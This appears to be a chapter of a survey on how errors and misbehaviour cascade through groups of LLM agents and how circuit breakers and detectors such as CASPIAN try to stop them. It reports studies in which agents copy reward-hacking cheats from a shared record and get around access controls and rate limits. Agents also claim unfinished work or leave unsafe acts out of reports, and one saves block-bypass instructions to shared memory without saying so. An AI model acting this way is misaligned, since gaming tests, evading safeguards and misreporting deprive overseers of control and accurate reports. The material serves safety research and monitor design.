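In the models described so far, one contact is enough to pass on an error, as with a cold. Some behaviour spreads only by reinforcement, after several contacts have adopted it. Russo's *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) and *From Spark to Fire* both assume that one contact is enough. Harris and Topaz's *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (2026) models spread by reinforcement among people in institutions such as banks and police departments.

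Suppose the 100 agents still read five others each, but accept a claim only if at least three of the five rely on it, and 8% of the agents who hold the claim drop it each round. When 10% of the agents hold the claim, an agent with randomly placed contacts has less than a 1% chance of reading three who hold it, so new adoptions don't quite replace the agents who drop it. An error held by fewer than about 10% of the agents therefore fades, while one held by more spreads to most of them.

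A 10% trigger suits reinforced spread well because, even with a two-round delay, it stops the error at about the point where it becomes dangerous. The same trigger lets the single-contact cascade reach 54%. Lowering it to 2.5% would hold that cascade to about 18%, but would also halt the agents for every reinforced error that reached 2.5%, including those that would have faded unaided. The growth test doesn't help in choosing a trigger. At very low coverage, hardly any agent has three contacts with the error, so reinforced spread passes the test on any such network, however dangerous it becomes later.

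Language models show both kinds of spread. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked small open models whether they accepted a weather forecast, and varied how many of ten peers had endorsed it. Agents told to be trusting and easily swayed accepted it after a single endorsement, while agents told to be sceptical never did. An ordinary agent needed 3 endorsements from experts, or about 9 from unreliable peers, to accept a plausible forecast.

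How readily a post spreads also depends on its content. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, had agents running a small model decide whether to share political posts. When one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared a post about the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time. Under the same condition, agents shared each of three other posts at most 23% of the time.

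They then simulated 1,000 agents with an average of five contacts each and measured what share had to share a post initially for it to reach half the network. It was about 6% for the gun post and 21% for the most resistant one. A breaker set at 10% would trip on the gun post after its tipping point, when any delay would let it keep spreading, and on the resistant post long before it was likely to reach half the network. With only two contacts per agent, the gun post tipped even sooner, at about 3%, while the other posts found it harder to spread. Reducing the links between agents could therefore help one cascade spread and hinder another.

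Coverage, the proportion of an agent's contacts that have shared a post, also doesn't fully predict whether the agent will share it. At 20% coverage, an agent almost never shared a post when it had 10 contacts, but with 100 contacts it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

Reinforcement helps claims spread in tight groups, where an agent's contacts are also linked to one another. In the weather experiment, claims near their tipping point reached an average of 67% of the agents in a clustered network and 43% in a random one with the same number of links. This is a problem for a breaker based on total coverage, because if the 100 agents work in teams of six, an error can spread through a whole team while reaching only 6% of all agents.

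Harris and Topaz prove exactly when a group is safe from reinforced spread. In their model, each agent has a threshold, and each of its contacts has a weight for how strongly it influences that agent. No set of up to k starting agents can trigger a cascade if, and only if, the k largest weights on every agent add up to less than its threshold. Suppose the pump company's reviewer accepted a date only when three sources of equal weight agreed, so that no two sources could persuade it by themselves. The two workers accept the plan on the planner's word alone, which gives the reviewer its three sources, so the group is not safe from even a single wrong agent. The theorem covers any starting point, which makes it useful against novel cascades, but an engineer needs to know every weight and threshold to apply it, and both can change with the claim.

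### Faults among the changes of coding agents

Russo applies the single-contact idea to software repositories, where many coding agents work on the same files. In this model, faults spread between pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. Two pull requests are in contention if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. A fault in one can then enter the other, for instance when an agent alters correct code to match a faulty function it has just received. Once that happens, undoing the first change does not repair the repository, because the fault remains in the second.

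The model has one boundary:

R = q × κ

Here q is the probability that a fault crosses from one contending change to another, and κ is the average number of further changes it can reach from there. If k is the number of changes that a given change contends with, κ is (average of k² − average of k) ÷ average of k. In a large random network, a fault keeps spreading if R = qκ exceeds 1, so the critical value of q is 1/κ.

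Squaring k gives great weight to a few heavily connected changes. Ten changes in a ring, each contending with two others, have κ = 1. If one large change contends with nine small ones, the average number of contending changes falls from 2 to 1.8, but κ rises to 4, because a fault that reaches the large change from a small one can spread to the other eight.

Russo reconstructed these links for 33,105 changes by coding agents in 2,731 public repositories. Thirteen of the repositories, which contained 42.5% of the changes, had a critical q below 5%. In a random network with their pattern of contention, a fault that crossed 5% of links would sustain itself.

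Nobody knows whether real faults cross that often. Russo tried to measure q by planting faults in 20 pairs of changes but got no usable trials. The analysis therefore shows where a fault would have many routes, but not whether faults take them. The links also accumulated over seven months. The busiest repository received 8,911 changes in that time, but no repository ever had more than 139 open at once.

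In the model, a small error in a limit set near the boundary can greatly increase the expected damage. In its simplest form, the expected number of faulty changes is 1 ÷ (1 − R), which is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Russo suggests admitting new changes only while κ stays below 1/q. If the estimate of q were 10% too low, a team that believed it was running at R = 0.9 would be at about 1, and the expected damage would have no upper bound in a large network.

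### What the models hold constant

*From Spark to Fire* treats β and δ as constants for each setting. However, β can vary within one topology. In the paper's fits to attack logs, two frameworks with a star layout had β values of 0.22 and 0.47, with final infection rates of 42% and nearly 100%. The wording of a claim and its apparent source can also change β, as the forecasts from experts and unreliable peers showed.

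The recovery rate δ is not stable either. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed permanent believers in a claim among 30 agents, waited until every agent believed it, and then removed the permanent believers. The remaining agents went on believing the claim. An agent is much less likely to drop a claim that all its contacts believe, so δ can fall towards zero just when operators need agents to recover. A breaker that only removed the source of an error would leave this kind of consensus intact.

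The models also follow only one error at a time. A dozen unrelated errors could each spread to 8% of the agents, below a 10% trigger, while almost every agent held one of them.

Finally, someone has to know how the agents are connected, and a list of permitted links is not quite enough. Niu and colleagues show that the effect of extra links depends on how agents divide their influence. If every link carries the same amount of influence, more links mean faster early growth. But if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, and the agents are equally susceptible, the number of links doesn't affect the growth test.

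A test of the first case used six copies of the model grok-4.3. As the number of contacts rose from 2 to 4 to 5, the average number of agents that immediately adopted a planted error rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67, always a third of those exposed. The agents had instructions on how reliable each source was and followed them in all 420 decisions, so the test does more to confirm that adoptions rise in proportion to contacts than to measure how gullible agents are. Real agents may also communicate through channels that no diagram shows, such as a shared file store that they begin to use for messages.

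### Two runs with the same reading

If a harmless run and a harmful run give the same readings, no threshold on those readings, fixed or adaptive, can separate them, even with better estimates of β, δ and the graph. The breaker either halts both runs, so that one halt is a false trip, or halts neither and misses the cascade. Halting at random doesn't help, since both runs then have the same chance of being stopped.

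More often the readings overlap only partly. Suppose the pump company's agents exchange more than 30 messages on 10% of ordinary days and on 40% of days with a wrong date. A breaker that trips above 30 messages then gives a false alarm on 10% of ordinary days and misses 60% of the days with a wrong date. For any threshold, the two error rates add up to at least the overlap between the two distributions of readings.

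In several models, the same measurement can accompany different patterns of spread. Yu and colleagues point out that different patterns of adopting and correcting an error can end in the same verdict on the final answer, so checking only final answers cannot distinguish them. In Russo's model, suppose three changes to one file are open one after another, each overlapping the next, and a fault has a 50% chance of crossing each overlap. If agents take in one another's work only after it merges, a fault in the first change affects 1.75 changes on average, counting itself, while a fault in the last affects only that change. The contention graph, and therefore κ, is the same in both cases. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that near the tipping point, the same claim under identical conditions sometimes took over the group and sometimes did not, so a reading at the start could not have predicted which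 would happen.

Error coverage has the same problem. The models treat it as known because the researchers planted the error and knew what to look for. At the pump company, all four agents rely on the planner's delivery date whether it is right or wrong, so the share of agents using it is 100% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the company needs a different check, such as comparing the date in the plan with the supplier's original email.

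## Experiments that plant an error or a bad habit in a group of agents

Researchers who plant an error know what to look for, so they can count the agents that rely on it, which the pump company couldn't do. But they can only study cascades that somebody has already thought of. Their experiments can show how agents pass errors on, but not how often unforeseen cascades would happen in practice.

### One outdated notice in six frameworks

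In *From Spark to Fire*, the planted error was an outdated notice that a data source had moved. The researchers added it to the standing instructions of one agent in a group of three or four, whose roles included planning, coding and reviewing. They repeated this in six frameworks (software kits for building groups of agents). An agent counted as having adopted the notice if it repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the notice only to reject it.

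Every agent adopted the notice in five of the frameworks. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did, with large differences between runs. The notice moved down chains one agent at a time. In stars, adoption jumped as soon as the central agent adopted the notice, and in meshes it reached every agent within three messages. A breaker that takes a few messages to react would have had few agents left to protect, except in the chains.

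In the two star frameworks, all the agents adopted the notice when it started at the centre. When it started with an outer worker, the adoption rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The researchers conclude that the central agent acts as a barrier to errors from the outer workers. But each group had four agents, so one agent is 25% of the group. If the rates are averages over the agents, then in many runs even the worker with the notice never used it, perhaps because the central agent gave it nothing to do. Idle workers could explain part of the difference.

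The researchers also measured how much contaminated work had built up by the time somebody corrected the error. It came to 1.0 rounds for a correction at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. A late halt therefore leaves more to clean up, and a breaker's reset has to allow for that. The figure was bound to rise with time, and it doesn't measure whether the corrections worked.

The main limit of the experiment is that the notice was in the agents' standing instructions, which agents are supposed to trust and which this group had no reason to doubt. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final product, although in one framework it did so in 47% of runs on maths problems. Errors presented as authoritative spread much further. The near-total adoption of the notice is therefore evidence only about errors that agents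 have reason to trust. The pump company's wrong date was such an error, because the workers' job was to follow the plan.

### Errors that fade along a chain

Agents can also remove one another's errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split the 1,250 answers into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for lack of support, using a set of reference facts and a language model's judgement.

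In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, so the later answers contained less unsupported material. Accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues explain the combination by following individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error survived unchanged | 21.3% |
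| The next agent weakened it | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The error grew worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed into another | 1.6% |

Deleting a doubtful sentence lowers the score for unsupported claims without adding anything true, and some true sentences disappeared too.

The chain probably accounts for only part of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 apparently always answered first and LLaMA-3-70B third, because each model's average score matches the average for that position to the last digit. LLaMA may make fewer unsupported claims wherever it is placed. In a smaller comparison of different orders, chains with GPT-5.3 last ended at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it answered first. So the earlier answers did help, but they lowered the score by 0.08 or 0.09 rather than 0.15.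 GPT-5.3's accuracy was practically the same in both positions, which suggests that the small loss of accuracy in the main runs came from the choice of last model.

Even so, this is a real improvement. It can occur even though nearly every agent adopted the outdated notice, because the notice experiment follows a single claim and counts the agents that rely on it, while this one averages over all the claims in an answer. Suppose the first agent writes 20 claims, 8 of them unsupported, and the third agent's version has 5 unsupported claims out of 20. The unsupported share has fallen from 40% to 25%, but if one of the 5 is a wrong delivery date that all three agents repeated, the coverage of that error is still 100%.

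The agents also differed in what they could check. Every large model has been trained on text about photosynthesis, so a second agent can often recognise a wrong statement about it. Training can't supply facts such as whether a particular company has moved its data or when 2,000 motors will arrive, so an agent can catch errors about them only if it has access to the original source. Consistent with this, a single agent that could retrieve documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, although its answers contained more unsupported claims.

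This is a problem for a breaker that monitors average quality. At the pump company, a reviewer could clarify a dozen vague sentences in the plan but leave the wrong date in place. The quality score would improve even though the only error that mattered got through.

A direct comparison would require planting one error in these chains and following it. Jamshidi and colleagues list such runs among their set-ups, along with chains of five and seven agents, but the paper gives no results for them.

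### Errors in one agent's input and in everybody's

Yu and colleagues planted errors either in the input of one agent or in material that several agents shared. The agents worked in six kinds of workflow, including a chain, a debate, a vote and a mesh, and answered questions that required facts from more than one document. When the error reached only one agent, the accuracy of the final answers fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When it was in the shared material, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points.

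The effect also depended on the workflow. With a shared error and the same 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

Groups of agents can therefore absorb one agent's error fairly well if the others can see the evidence themselves. In the pump company, only the planner opened the supplier's email, so its misreading became part of the material all the agents shared. Although the error began in one agent, its effect would be closer to that of a shared error.

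### Predicting spread from each agent's responses

Yu and colleagues' prediction method, REPA, combines each agent's measured responses along every path through the workflow. It uses a separate model's scores of how much the planted error changed each input and output.

Suppose a planner passes on 80% of a change, a worker 50% of what it receives, and a reviewer 90%. The final change is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36% of the original. If a second worker also connects the planner to the reviewer, that path adds its own contribution. The real method does this for four kinds of error at once, and lets a change of one kind produce a change of another.

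REPA ranked the tested conditions in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicts the final change directly from the planted one. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.23 on average and the regression's by 0.25. An engineer could use REPA to decide which of two workflows is more vulnerable, but not to choose a trigger value, which depends on the size of the change.

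If each agent responds to errors the same way wherever it sits, an engineer can measure those responses in advance and multiply them along a path that no error has yet taken, to predict a cascade that nobody has seen. Yu and colleagues did not test this. They estimated the responses separately for every workflow, using several kinds and positions of error, and then made predictions for new questions in the same workflow. Even with familiar workflows, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. For a cascade through a channel missing from the diagram, such as a shared folder, the engineer would have no measured response to use.

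The prediction also needs the size of the initial change, which is measured by comparing the run with one that has no planted error. A company in normal operation has only one run. REPA is therefore more useful for deciding where to put checks than for triggering a halt. It might also help staff decide which agent to stop. In a test that disabled one agent, the method identified the right one 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. This also required a healthy run for comparison.

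Yu and colleagues took 100 measurements of each agent's responses, because the estimates varied a great deal with only five and improved little beyond 100. A company that changes its model or prompts would presumably have to measure again.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can pick up behavior from one another, as well as claims like the false "supplier confirmed" entries in the pump company's log. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

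Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its code produced the wrong answer the test expected.

Most experiments used OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' latest code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

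A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and nobody had planted a cheat. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without it. An engineer listing possible causes of a cascade would probably have overlooked an accurate description of the acceptance rule.

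Because the cheats arose on their own, the agents that saw one may have been working on problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid dealt with this by planting cheats in the record. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, up from 44% with none. The share rose from 9% to 86% among agents running gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% among those running gpt-5.6-terra. Adding two more cheats raised the share by at most another 10 percentage points. Since most of the increase came from the first cheat, a threshold that requires several agents to misbehave would trigger late.

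Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be unwise to assume that any one company's models are immune. Mixing models within a group might still slow the spread of cheating, but these experiments did not test that.

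A breaker that counts failed tests would become less likely to trip as this cascade spreads. Honest agents fail the faulty test every time, which would raise the count. As more agents cheat, more tests pass and the count falls, so the system would look healthiest when all of them are cheating.

In one of Vaid's comparisons, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Researchers who plant errors they wrote themselves may therefore underestimate how readily real ones spread.

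### A cheat in a network of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without any label. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. In the networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

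The planted cheat cannot account for all of the first round's 11% cheating rate, because it had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents who were free to choose. Seeing others fail probably led some agents to look for another way to pass. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, though they had no cheat to copy. Copying therefore does not explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%, since neighbouring agents were often reacting to similar failures.

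On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The set-up was the same, so something about the problem must have prevented the spread. Two problems are too few to show what a typical network would do. All the tasks in the study were programming problems with one faulty test, so it is still unknown how readily agents copy a false log entry or an unnecessary purchase.

### What rejection and warnings did

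The cheating may continue even after a reviewer catches it. The following results come from separate experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
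| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. Vaid suggests that the record shows agents how to cheat as well as making cheating seem permitted. The rejected entry contains code that passes the faulty test, which correct code cannot do.

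A fall from 96% to 34% may not be enough to stop a spread, though it would be a success for most safeguards. If six other agents read each rejected cheat and a third of them copy it, each cheat leads to two more. For the cheating to die out, fewer than one in six readers would have to copy it. Removing the rejected code from the record seems an obvious remedy, and Vaid proposes testing this in future work.

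Warnings worked well if they came early. With one cheater in a record of six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, most agents followed the check and ignored the warning. A circuit breaker that halts the agents before the check accepts the first cheat therefore prevents much more cheating than one that halts them shortly afterward, even if only one agent has cheated in both cases.

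Resetting agents looks more promising on new tasks. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were given a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the habit therefore stayed in the conversation and did not pass into the notes. A breaker that pauses and resumes the same agents would preserve the habit, while one that replaces them with fresh agents would remove most of it, as long as the cheat is no longer in the shared record.

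### What agents do when something is missing or refused

Some cascades may start without a false claim or a bad example. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave single agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page, and simulated an ordinary fault. A file or page was missing, the agent lacked permission, or a website temporarily refused further requests. There was no attacker, and in many cases the task was impossible.

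In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the researchers rated at least one of the agent's actions as unsafe, with medium or high severity. The agent searched through unrelated files, contacted strangers, got around access controls or claimed to have finished work that it had not done. Agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the researchers found only one action of that severity.

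A language model did most of the rating. It agreed with human experts on 96.5% of the labels in a check of 260 acts, but a second model agreed with it only 82% of the time on whether a run contained any unsafe act. The category is also broad, and all 2,000 runs contained a fault. The 65% therefore does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The comparison with the fault-free runs is much stronger evidence, because both sets of runs used the same tasks.

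The main tests used OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and smaller tests used Gemini, Grok and Claude. Five of the 13 kinds of unsafe act became steadily more common in OpenAI's newer and larger models, and telling a model to think longer did not reduce them. Models newer than those tested may still behave better.

In one trial run, an agent could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it downloaded every text file in the researcher's public code repositories. One of them was a well-known set of dangerous requests for testing AI safety. The search was harmless, but the model provider's automatic safeguard flagged and blocked the account. People had to sort out the result, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

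A limit on the number of steps would catch some of these runs, because agents took two to three times as many steps after a fault, and runs with unsafe acts were longer still. But agents also use the extra steps to solve problems legitimately. In a first analysis by Jha and colleagues, such a limit made the agents much less useful.

### Whether a tripped breaker can start a new cascade

An open software breaker answers every call with an immediate error. To an agent, these errors look much like the temporary refusals that Jha and colleagues simulated. A breaker that stops one cascade might therefore start another. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested what spreads when a breaker trips in a group of agents.

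The first step has good support. Jha and colleagues tested GPT-5 agents on a website that refused further requests, and recorded 44 cases of agents getting around the restriction in 72 runs. The software around the model made a large difference, with 17 cases in 18 runs for one agent program and 2 in 18 for OpenAI's Codex. However, Codex also made 14 false or unsupported claims in its 18 runs.

False claims may be the more dangerous reaction in a group. A refused call is easy to count, but if the agent invents a result instead of reporting the refusal, the other agents receive an ordinary-looking answer and the errors stop. The breaker would have turned an easily detected service fault into false content that it can't detect.

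A cascade also requires the reaction to reach other agents. One run in a small test of Claude Opus 4.8 came close to this. The agent was looking for a dataset that had never existed. It discovered that something was blocking its access to certain websites, stopped, and recorded this in the project's memory. Because it was set to continue until it reached its goal, it then started again, got around the block, and saved instructions for doing so in the same memory, where later agents would find them. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not that it had saved the instructions.

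No second agent read that memory in the experiment. Vaid's results make it plausible that a second agent would have followed the instructions, since agents readily copied a working method from a shared record even when a reviewer had rejected it. But those agents were writing code to pass a test, so the finding may not apply to copying a way around a network block.

At the pump company, the sequence might start when a server crashes and a breaker correctly blocks the purchasing system after five failed calls. The purchasing worker orders by email instead and writes in the shared log that this works. The scheduling worker reads the log and starts arranging deliveries by email as well. Nobody now checks the orders against the spending limit, because the purchasing system ran that check.

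The risk grows with the number of agents that encounter the refusal. If each has a 10% chance of looking for a way around it, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of 20 agents does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Agents that share a model won't be independent, so in practice nearly all of them may look for a way around it, or almost none. Once one agent finds a workaround, a single entry in a shared record could be enough to spread it to the others.

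Breakers still make sense against retry storms, where continued calls are certain to do harm and a workaround is only possible. But the wording of the refusal has to be treated as part of the breaker's design. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives the agent more information than a bare error would. If a call breaks a firm rule, such as one about who may receive an email, the monitor blocks it and names the rule. If the agent has merely made more calls than is usual for the task, the monitor holds the next call and prompts the agent to reconsider.

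After each such request, the monitor raises the limit by half to avoid interrupting the agent constantly, but it does not loosen the firm rules. A limit of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, then about 68, so an agent that persists through three requests has more than three times its original allowance. This is reasonable for a long but legitimate task, and much less so for an agent trying to get around a block.

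Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Vaid's instructions gave them one by telling them to stop and explain, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault every time. Most of the other models still cheated once they had seen a cheat accepted, so the option helps only some agents.

An operator can test how halting the agents affects their behavior without having a particular cascade in mind. The operator trips the circuit breaker in a copy of the system where nothing is wrong, then compares what the agents do with an uninterrupted run of the same tasks. Any emails, permission changes or shared-memory entries that appear only in the interrupted run are effects of the halt.

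## Detection tests: fixed rules against measures that adapt

Most published trigger rules for agent systems use small round numbers. *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework* (Liu, 2026) takes an agent out of service after three consecutive failed deliveries and suspends a chain of tasks after two consecutive failed audits. The agents in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) give up after three consecutive rejections if the conversation is also stagnating or escalating, and after eight turns in any case. *PAST-Bench* (2026) compares, on the same tasks, agent programs whose built-in limits range from 30 to 100 steps and from 300 to 1,200 seconds. These wide ranges suggest that the designers relied more on judgement than on measurement.

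### Whether anyone tried the fixed rules on unfamiliar cascades

*Maat* (2026) reports a direct test of a circuit breaker in a system that checks agents' work against written contracts. The breaker never tripped on a healthy pipeline and always tripped on one that the researchers had engineered to fail chronically. However, the breaker was designed to catch chronic failure, and the paper describes these results as targeted tests of single mechanisms. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* gives one group of agents four extra rules for detecting a deadlock. Only one rule ever fired, so the study doesn't show how well the other three work.

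Liu's framework also pauses and isolates an agent if its health score, the trust margin, falls to 0.20. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines 11 factors, 5 of which the agent's own model assesses. In the near-failure Liu describes, the score fell to 0.535, still far above the breaker's threshold. Liu presents this as a successful early warning because ordinary monitoring still showed a healthy system. However, under the framework's own scale, a score of 0.535 leads only to closer monitoring.

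The closest evidence to a test on unfamiliar failures comes from an operating record. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. In one incident, an agent made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so a breaker that counted errors could not trip, and a person eventually stopped the run. The platform now also has breakers that detect lack of progress, including one that trips after four identical calls. That breaker would have ended this loop 50 calls earlier, but it would miss an agent that changed one character in each call.

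One of the new breakers compared the failures in successive rounds of repair and tripped if nothing had changed. For one class of failure, it compared only the name of the failing check, which stays the same however many defects the agent fixes, so the breaker was certain to trip in the third round. It stopped a component whose tests had improved from a crash to five failures and then to two. All six components were working at one point in that run, but only three were working at the end. A higher threshold would only have delayed the false trip, because the check's name would still have stayed the same.

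Shaikh and colleagues count twelve incidents in which a safeguard blocked correct work. The longest took 107 agent turns without producing an accepted change. All twelve come from one platform, whose builders diagnosed the incidents themselves and probably wrote down the more interesting ones. The record therefore gives good examples of how fixed rules fail, but no failure rates.

### How CASPIAN looks for a cascade

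Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, try to detect cascades from changes in how strongly agents influence one another. Their detector, also called CASPIAN, repeats the same steps after every turn:

1. For each pair of agents, it predicts the receiver's behaviour from a moving average of what that agent did before. It then estimates how much of the remaining behaviour the sender's activity explains. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tools and execution data, such as delays and errors.
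2. It combines the four channels into one table, with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver, and scales the entries so that very active agents do not dominate.
3. It computes the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. Their ratio, R = λ₂/λ₁, lies between 0 and 1. The spectral gap is g = 1 − R.
4. A condition called WATCH holds if λ₁, R and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ have all risen since the previous turn.
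5. If WATCH holds, CASPIAN raises the alarm at once on two further conditions. R must have jumped (a "phase shift"), or the influence must extend over several channels. There must also be a strong enough route through the agents.
6. If these conditions fail, CASPIAN waits for a persistence window of 1/g turns, rounded up. It then raises the alarm if WATCH held in at least half of those turns and at least one of them had a phase shift or influence over several channels.

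The reasoning is that any burst of influence that ordinary teamwork can produce fades while one pattern stays dominant, whereas in a cascade several patterns grow together and reinforce one another.

Suppose the pump company's planner influences a worker, the worker influences the reviewer, and the reviewer influences the planner. In a ring like this, the singular values are simply the three entries of the table, in order of size. Take these scaled entries as given:

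| | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to worker (λ₁) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Worker to reviewer (λ₂) | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Reviewer to planner | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| λ₁ + λ₂ | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Gap g | 0.50 | 0.30 |

WATCH holds at turn 5. For the route check, CASPIAN looks for the route whose weakest link is strongest. That is the route from the planner through the worker to the reviewer, and its weakest link is 0.42. CASPIAN compares this with an average in which stronger links count for more:

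(0.60² + 0.42² + 0.20²) ÷ (0.60 + 0.42 + 0.20) = 0.47

The route is too weak to raise an alarm yet. The window is 1/0.30 = 3.3 turns, rounded up to 4, so it runs from turn 5 to turn 8. If WATCH holds in just one more of those turns, the alarm goes off at turn 8.

The window gets longer as the gap narrows, from 2 turns at a gap of 0.5 to 10 turns at a gap of 0.1. An alarm can therefore take longest when agents are already tightly coupled, and any delay in stopping them adds to that time.

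### Conditions that have no effect as printed

The phase-shift test compares the relative change in R with the narrowing of the gap. Let R₀ be the ratio in the previous turn and d the rise since then. Because g = 1 − R, the gap narrows by the same d, and the test becomes:

d ÷ R₀ > d

WATCH already requires d to be above 0. R cannot exceed 1, so if it has just risen, R₀ was below 1, and dividing by R₀ makes d larger. The test therefore passes every time WATCH holds. In the example, 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40, which is more than 0.20. The paper's appendix repeats the whole procedure with the test unchanged.

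If there is always a phase shift, it doesn't matter whether the influence extends over several channels. The route check has a similar flaw. Its definition allows any route up to a maximum length, including a single link, and the strongest link is always at least as strong as an average of all the links. The pump company's agents failed the check only because the example required a route of at least two links. Under the printed definition, the planner's 0.60 link would pass by itself, so the alarm would go off whenever WATCH held and the persistence window would never begin.

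The scaling is also a problem for WATCH. The formula divides each entry by the square root of the product of the sender's total outgoing influence and the receiver's total incoming influence. If both totals come from the same turn's table, λ₁ is always 1. In the ring, for example, each agent has one link out and one link in, so every influence becomes 1, as 0.60 does in 0.60 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.60) = 1. λ₁ could then rise only through a tiny constant that the formula includes to avoid dividing by zero.

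The software that Venkatesh and colleagues tested evidently worked differently from the printed rules. When they raised the threshold for influence over several channels from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of attacks detected within five turns fell from 75.2% to 71.0%, though under the printed rules it could not have changed. Their results are good evidence about this general kind of detector, but an engineer could not rebuild the detector they tested from the formulas alone.

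### The test on 2,908 runs

Venkatesh and colleagues took 727 scenarios from two collections of tests for multi-agent systems. In 558 of them somebody attacks the agents, for example by planting instructions or making several agents collude, and the other 169 are harmless. Running every scenario in four frameworks gave 2,908 traces, which are records of complete runs. The competing detectors included language models acting as judges, which read either the whole run or a fixed number of recent turns. These are the results for the AutoGen framework:

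| Detector | Attacks detected at a 5% false-positive rate | Attacks detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, one turn | 41.2% | 21.5% |
| Judge, 5 turns | 52.8% | 33.6% |
| Judge, 10 turns | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| Judge, whole run | 71.3% | not applicable |
| BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents in the message network | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% |

CASPIAN's figure for another framework, LLM Debate, looks wrong. The comparison with other detectors lists it as 84.2%, but no value in the breakdown by attack type is above 76.1%, and the weighted average of those values is about 74%. That is still well above the ten-turn judge's 57.5%.

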